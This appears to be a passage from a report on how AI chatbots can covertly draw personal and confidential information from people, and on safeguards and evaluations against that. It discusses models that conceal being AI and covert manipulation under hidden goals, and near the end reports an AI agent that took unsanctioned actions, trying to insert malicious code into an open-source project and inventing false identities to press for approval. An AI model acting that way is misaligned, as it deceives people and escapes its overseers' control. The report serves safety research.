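| Romance fraud | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

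Gressel and colleagues reported a 0% detection rate for romance fraud because every flag on those dialogues was a mistake. For example, OpenAI's filter flagged an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

Occasional errors in very long conversations would be enough to produce even the 18.8% false-alarm rate. If a dialogue has about 280 messages and each has a chance *p* of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁸⁰. That equals 18.8% when *p* is about 0.0007, or one false alarm in roughly 1,300 messages.

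Only Llama Guard's result is much use for judging how well filters detect fraud, because the other two filters look mainly for abusive or otherwise harmful speech and missed the tax scams too. Llama Guard caught nearly all the tax scams, which contained threats and urgent demands, so it can work when the wording reveals the crime. A question about someone's job or family doesn't reveal a crime. The harm comes from why the questioner wants the answer and how the answers add up over weeks. In the compounds, senior staff also take over before the theft, so the company whose model wrote the friendly messages may never see a request for money.

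The test didn't cover the monitoring that AI companies do across whole accounts, which is how Anthropic and OpenAI found the fake dating services. Gressel and colleagues recommend similar monitoring for conversations, using software that follows a chat over time and looks for suspicious sequences, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investment. This suits fraud better than elicitation, since someone who only wants information never has to mention money. Repeated questions about one subject might be a sign of elicitation, but doctors and curious friends ask those too.

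The rarity of covert elicitation makes it even harder to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of a million conversations are covert elicitation, and that a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 800 conversations correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so only about 7% of its flags are right. A company could use these flags to choose which accounts to investigate, but it couldn't fairly close accounts based on them alone.

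### Asking a chatbot whether it is an AI

Gressel and colleagues also gave human personas to three leading early-2025 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and asked them directly whether they were AI. No model said it was AI in any trial.

The UK AI Security Institute's *RealityTest*, published in June 2026, is a much larger test. The institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, first asked 784 people from 49 countries how they would find out whether they were dealing with an AI. It collected 3,152 typed or spoken attempts in five languages. Only 31% of people asked directly. Others asked about the supposed person's life, proposed a video call or asked for something a chatbot would supply but a stranger probably wouldn't, such as a cupcake recipe. People were much less direct in dating scenarios, presumably because the question could offend a real match.

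The institute then tested 17 text models and six speech models with these attempts. When asked directly, the text models' rates of disclosing that they were AI ranged from 8% to 92%, and the speech models' from 10% to 57%. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed in 13% of interactions and its newer GPT-5.1 in 86%. The wording of the question explained 26% to 37% of the variation in answers, compared with 10% to 18% for the choice of model. A test that uses only a few invented questions can therefore misrepresent a model, and *RealityTest* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly relied on such questions.

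Two of the findings indicate that a model's honesty about being an AI protects people more from a careless company than from a determined fraudster. Models were less likely to disclose that they were AI in scenarios involving scams or fake dating profiles than in customer service, even when their instructions didn't mention disclosure. Deployers could also use the system prompt to suppress disclosure in every model.

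AI companies could try to train models to answer sincere questions honestly even if a deployer instructs them not to. Sincerity is hard to recognise, because someone who has chosen to role-play with a companion chatbot may ask a question without wanting it to drop the character.

A model that always admitted to being an AI could still conceal its purpose, as the engineer's support chatbot might. Some people fear judgement less from a machine, so telling them it is an AI could lead them to say more.

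### Letting people edit what they revealed

Another safeguard lets people take back information they have shared. In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) tested this on 188 Americans whom a chatbot had interviewed about using AI in job interviews, a subject on which some had something to hide. The researchers had randomly assigned them to three groups. One group submitted the transcript unchanged, and another could edit it freely before submitting it. The third could also edit freely, with help from a language model that highlighted details that might identify the person and offered to replace each with a label or a vaguer phrase, such as "young adult" for an exact age.

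| | No editing | Free editing | Editing with AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 62 | 60 |
| Identifying details per message in the final transcript | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.107 |
| Change in identifying details after editing | – | +2.6% | −41.2% |
| Share of edits that removed identifying details | – | 19% | 95% |
| Quality of answers (0 to 8) | 4.92 | 5.24 | 4.95 |

Free editing slightly increased the number of identifying details because some people used it to expand their answers. People who could edit freely felt about as much in control of their privacy as those who got AI suggestions, which Li and colleagues call a potential false sense of safety.

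The 41% reduction measures the effect of the suggestions better than the gap between the groups does, because the people with AI suggestions had apparently revealed less before they edited anything. Their final rate of 0.107 after a 41.2% cut implies a starting rate of about 0.18, compared with about 0.25 in the other groups. The difference may be chance, or the people with suggestions may have been more careful because they knew software would check for private details.

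Li and colleagues report no significant difference in answer quality. Their confidence intervals suggest that the free-editing group's answers were slightly better, perhaps because people added to them. Answers edited with AI suggestions were about as good as unedited ones, so researchers who offer this protection seem to lose little quality.

The tool's users removed the smallest share of their identifying details when they had started with the most. The quarter who began with the fewest details (3.5 on average) removed 62% of them, while the quarter who began with the most (13.3) removed 36%, which would leave them with about 8.5.

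Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone in the two editing groups to share their unedited transcript as well. Everyone agreed, though they could have refused without losing any pay, so even people who had just removed their employer's name ended up sharing it. They had good reason to trust a university's promise of confidentiality, but the result shows that an editing tool achieves little if the interviewer can ask for the original. A dishonest interviewer wouldn't need to ask, because the software would already have stored it.

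Zhan and colleagues decided not to publish the conversations from their trial, even with names removed, because a sequence of jobs and dates could be enough to identify someone. Software that looks for names, places and dates would also probably miss a description of an unreleased product, which may be the most sensitive part of the conversation.

### What users think they are protecting

Users need to know what information to protect before they can protect it. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen surveyed 267 American chatbot users for *From Awareness to Practice*. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents averaged 2.4 for reading privacy policies and 2.0 for confidence that chatbots handle their data responsibly. Most distrusted the services, but only about 41% said they were likely to review their privacy settings after a conversation. The researchers recruited through social media and personal contacts,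 and 84% of the sample had a degree, so other users may know even less.

People were most hesitant to share credit card numbers (95%), social security numbers (91%) and phone numbers (83%). Seventy percent hesitated to share medical information, but only 29% hesitated over income and 11% over education. *'AI is from the devil.' Behaviors and Concerns Toward Personal Data Sharing* (Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues, 2025) asked 422 people, some of whom didn't use chatbots, what they shared. Users rarely gave chatbots identifiers or passwords, but often shared information about their health, lifestyle, standard of living and opinions.

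The two surveys' findings on health seem to conflict. The surveys used different samples, but the simpler explanation is that their questions differed. People may dislike the idea of giving a chatbot medical information and still describe a rash when they want to know what it is.

Both surveys suggest that users guard the kinds of data that banks and employers have taught them to protect. This helps against a thief who wants a card number but does little against a romance fraudster, who can choose a victim based on their job, hobbies and family life.

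### Where each safeguard acts

Zhan and colleagues propose several defences but tested none. They want users to learn how a sympathetic manner can draw out information, but add that people have limited attention and that developers shouldn't leave all the responsibility to users. Chatbots or other software could alert users to how much they have revealed, or block messages that contain personal details in an unsuitable context. The researchers see a problem with blocking messages, because a chatbot that builds rapport makes disclosure look suitable, and the software might also judge it suitable.

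Their last proposal is that companies hosting custom chatbots should audit them. OpenAI's store alone had more than three million when they wrote, and some could send what users typed to outside services. An audit has an advantage over a filter because the host can read the system prompt, which is often the only place where a deployer states the chatbot's real purpose. At ten minutes each, reviewing three million chatbots would take people 500,000 hours, so software would have to do most of the work.

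This table compares safeguards by where they act:

| Where it acts | Examples | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Refusing to collect personal data covertly, admitting to being an AI | Careless deployers and unskilled attackers | Determined deployers, and altered versions of open models |
| The deployer | Letting people edit transcripts, deleting what the task doesn't need | Oversharing with an honest organisation | A deployer who wants the data |
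| The platform | Auditing chatbots, looking for patterns across accounts | Large operations on one service | One patient operator, or a model on a private computer |
| The user | Giving vague or false answers, ending the chat | Questions that seem out of place | Questions that fit the conversation |
| The organisation with the secret | Limiting who knows it, checking callers' identities | Some leaks even when staff trust the wrong person | Staff who need to know the secret and talk about it |

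An organisation's own measures look the most dependable for protecting secrets, because they don't require anyone to recognise an AI or guess its purpose. For example, employees who were never told a launch date can't reveal it, even if they like whoever is asking. Warnings to staff are weaker. In the phone-fraud study by Figueiredo and colleagues, a third of people gave the information away even after the strongest warning.

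Someone who tells a companion chatbot about their divorce has no security department to protect them. They depend mostly on data-protection law and on the platform, which can see the chatbot's instructions and many conversations at once. If the chatbot runs on a private computer, no platform monitors it.

Gressel and colleagues suggest that users could also test a suspicious partner with tasks that people do better than AI, such as certain kinds of counting. This advice will become less reliable as models improve, because a task that exposes one model may not expose its successor, and the user would have no way of knowing.

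### What an evaluation should measure

Before releasing a model, AI companies could test how well it draws information out of people. The word "elicitation" may mislead anyone looking for such tests, because evaluators usually use it in a different sense. In the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, for instance, it means getting a model to show the full range of its abilities rather than getting information from people.

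A useful evaluation would record at least five outcomes:

- **Amount:** how many separate facts each person revealed.
- **Sensitivity:** how much each fact matters, using ratings that participants gave beforehand, since one person's salary is a secret and another's is public.
- **Truthfulness:** how many of the facts were correct.
- **Awareness:** what people thought the chatbot wanted and what they remembered telling it. Researchers should ask this before they explain the study, because hindsight changes the answer.
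- **Regret:** whether people wished they had said less, both when they learned the purpose and some weeks later.

The amount of information a chatbot collects is the easiest thing to measure, but the most misleading on its own. Suppose chatbot A collects 20 facts from each person, 60% of them true, and chatbot B collects 10, 95% of them true. A still looks better when only true facts are counted, with 12 to B's 9.5, even though 8 of its 20 facts are false.

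But A also collects eight false facts per person, compared with 0.5 for B, and an attacker can't tell which facts are false. If acting on a false fact hurts the attacker *c* times as much as a true one helps, A's facts are worth 12 − 8*c* and B's are worth 9.5 − 0.5*c*. B is more valuable to the attacker when *c* is greater than one third. For someone impersonating the victim to a bank, one wrong answer could end the attempt, so *c* may be much higher than that.

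Suspicion can also reverse the ranking. If 40% of A's users and 5% of B's become suspicious, and suspicious users reveal as much as the others, A gets 7.2 true facts per user from people who suspect nothing (12 × 0.6) and B gets 9.0 (9.5 × 0.95). Those facts are the most useful to an attacker, because the people who revealed them have no reason to change a password or warn a colleague. An evaluation that reported only the figures of 20 and 10 would wrongly rank A as more dangerous.

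### Comparisons and planted secrets

A result for one chatbot means little without a comparison. A web form with the same questions shows whether conversation adds anything. A chatbot that asks direct questions without any friendliness shows whether rapport adds anything. A trained human interviewer shows whether the AI does more than a person could, apart from being cheaper. None of the chatbot trials described so far included all three. Researchers would also need to equalise the time or the number of questions, or they might mistake faster questioning for better rapport. This was a problem in comparing the AI and human interviews of students.

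Such a trial is practical. If 30% of people reveal a secret under one method and 45% under another, researchers need about 160 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Four groups would take about 650 people and, with half-hour conversations, 80 hours of a human interviewer's time.

To test whether a model can draw out secrets, researchers would have to use invented ones, because real secrets are off limits. Each participant might play an employee and learn ten invented facts about a company, some public and some confidential. They would earn a bonus for each confidential fact they kept secret and another for completing a task that is easier if they talk, so they would have reasons both to talk and to stay silent, as real sources do. Because the researchers wrote the facts, they could check every answer. They could also give each person a random half of a longer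 list. If someone appeared to reveal a fact they had never received, the researchers would know it was a guess or a scoring error.

Participants should consent before they start, and the consent form should say that they will learn the study's full purpose only at the end. Zhan and colleagues used this approach, known as incomplete disclosure. Gressel and colleagues went further by telling participants that both of their partners were human. An ethics board approved this on the condition that the study had safeguards, including alerts for words suggesting distress and a review of messages twice a day. No cases of distress occurred.

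Participants who know they are guarding a planted secret will be more alert than an ordinary customer in a support chat. Researchers could make guarding the secret a small part of a longer task, so that people partly forget about it, as employees do. Participants also have no reason to feel ashamed of a planted secret or relieved after telling it, so the method would miss much of what leads people to confide in companion chatbots. The penalty for telling, a loss of a few dollars, is also mild. Researchers can use a trial like this to compare how much information different chatbots get out of people, but not to estimate how often employees would give away real secrets.

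### Why simulated targets aren't enough

Testing with simulated people is much cheaper than testing with real ones. A developer can run thousands of conversations overnight between the model under test and another model playing the target, without harming anyone. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model will try to draw out information when a deployer asks it to.

Simulated targets are a poor way to find out whether an AI system would succeed in drawing information out of real people. A simulated target has no job to lose and no regrets about what it said, and how readily it discloses information depends on its instructions. In the romance-scam experiment by Francis and colleagues, for example, the simulated targets always cooperated.

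Models also behave differently with real people than with simulated ones. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) found that a model used manipulative tactics more often in artificially generated conversations than in conversations with people. The AI Security Institute found that machine-written questions about identity were much less varied than those people wrote. A developer who relies on simulated targets should at least run part of the test on people and check that both versions rank the models in the same order.

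### What laboratories and governments test

MakeMeSay, one of OpenAI's persuasion tests for its o1 model in December 2024, sounds a lot like elicitation. In the test, one model tries to get another to say a particular codeword without arousing suspicion. Sherwood News reported that o1 succeeded against GPT-4o about 40% of the time with its safety measures in place and about 50% without them.

This test only partly resembles elicitation. The manipulating model has the codeword from the start, and the other model isn't hiding it. Success shows that a model can steer a conversation covertly, as an elicitor must, but the manipulating model gains no new information. The target is also a model, so it has all the weaknesses of simulated people.

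Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies in which 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India made decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements. A third read cards that favoured one option. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. The model also had instructions to use manipulative tactics in half of those conversations and not to deceive in the other half. The researchers measured whether people changed their minds and whether they would act on their new opinion, for example by giving up part of their bonus. At the end, everyone watched a video explaining the study and took a compulsory quiz to show that they had understood it.

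In the policy studies, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. But the two versions were about equally persuasive, and both did better than the cards on most measures, so how often a model tries to manipulate people is a poor guide to how well it succeeds. The same is probably true of elicitation, since the malicious chatbots in Zhan and colleagues' trial asked at similar rates but got different results. Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States on nearly every measure, which is a reason not to rely on tests from one country.

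None of these measurements shows how much people reveal. The eight tactics the researchers counted include appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. A chatbot could learn a company's plans by patiently asking someone about their work and sympathising with the answers. It could still get a perfect safety score, because it would use none of the eight tactics and would not change the person's opinions.

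Google DeepMind (2026) says it based its tests for harmful manipulation in models such as Gemini 3 Pro on these studies. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out the abilities at which a model would need extra protection, has the same emphasis. Its level for manipulation concerns models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in ways that cause severe harm. Google calls this level exploratory. Revealing a secret is a kind of behaviour, so the wording could arguably cover elicitation, but the published tests don't cover it.

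A model that persuades well may not be good at elicitation, so a test of persuasion may not measure both. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments in which AI persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of facts. An elicitor needs to get the other person talking, and a model that gives a lot of facts may leave them little to add.

The AI Security Institute's *RealityTest* measures what the model admits but not what the person does. The institute has also seen models deceive people without being told to. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unsanctioned actions during the institute's cybersecurity tests in 2026. In the most serious case, an AI agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created false online identities to press the project to approve it. The institute knew of no real-world harm but treated the matter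 as a serious security incident. The agent was not trying to get information, but a model that invents people to get code accepted might also invent them to get a password. A test that covers only what models do on a deployer's instructions would miss that.

No published test by these organisations appears to measure what a model gets people to reveal, though they may run such tests privately. Google DeepMind could adapt its existing setup, which already includes participants, hidden goals, a comparison group and debriefing. It would need to give some participants a secret to keep and count how many kept it.
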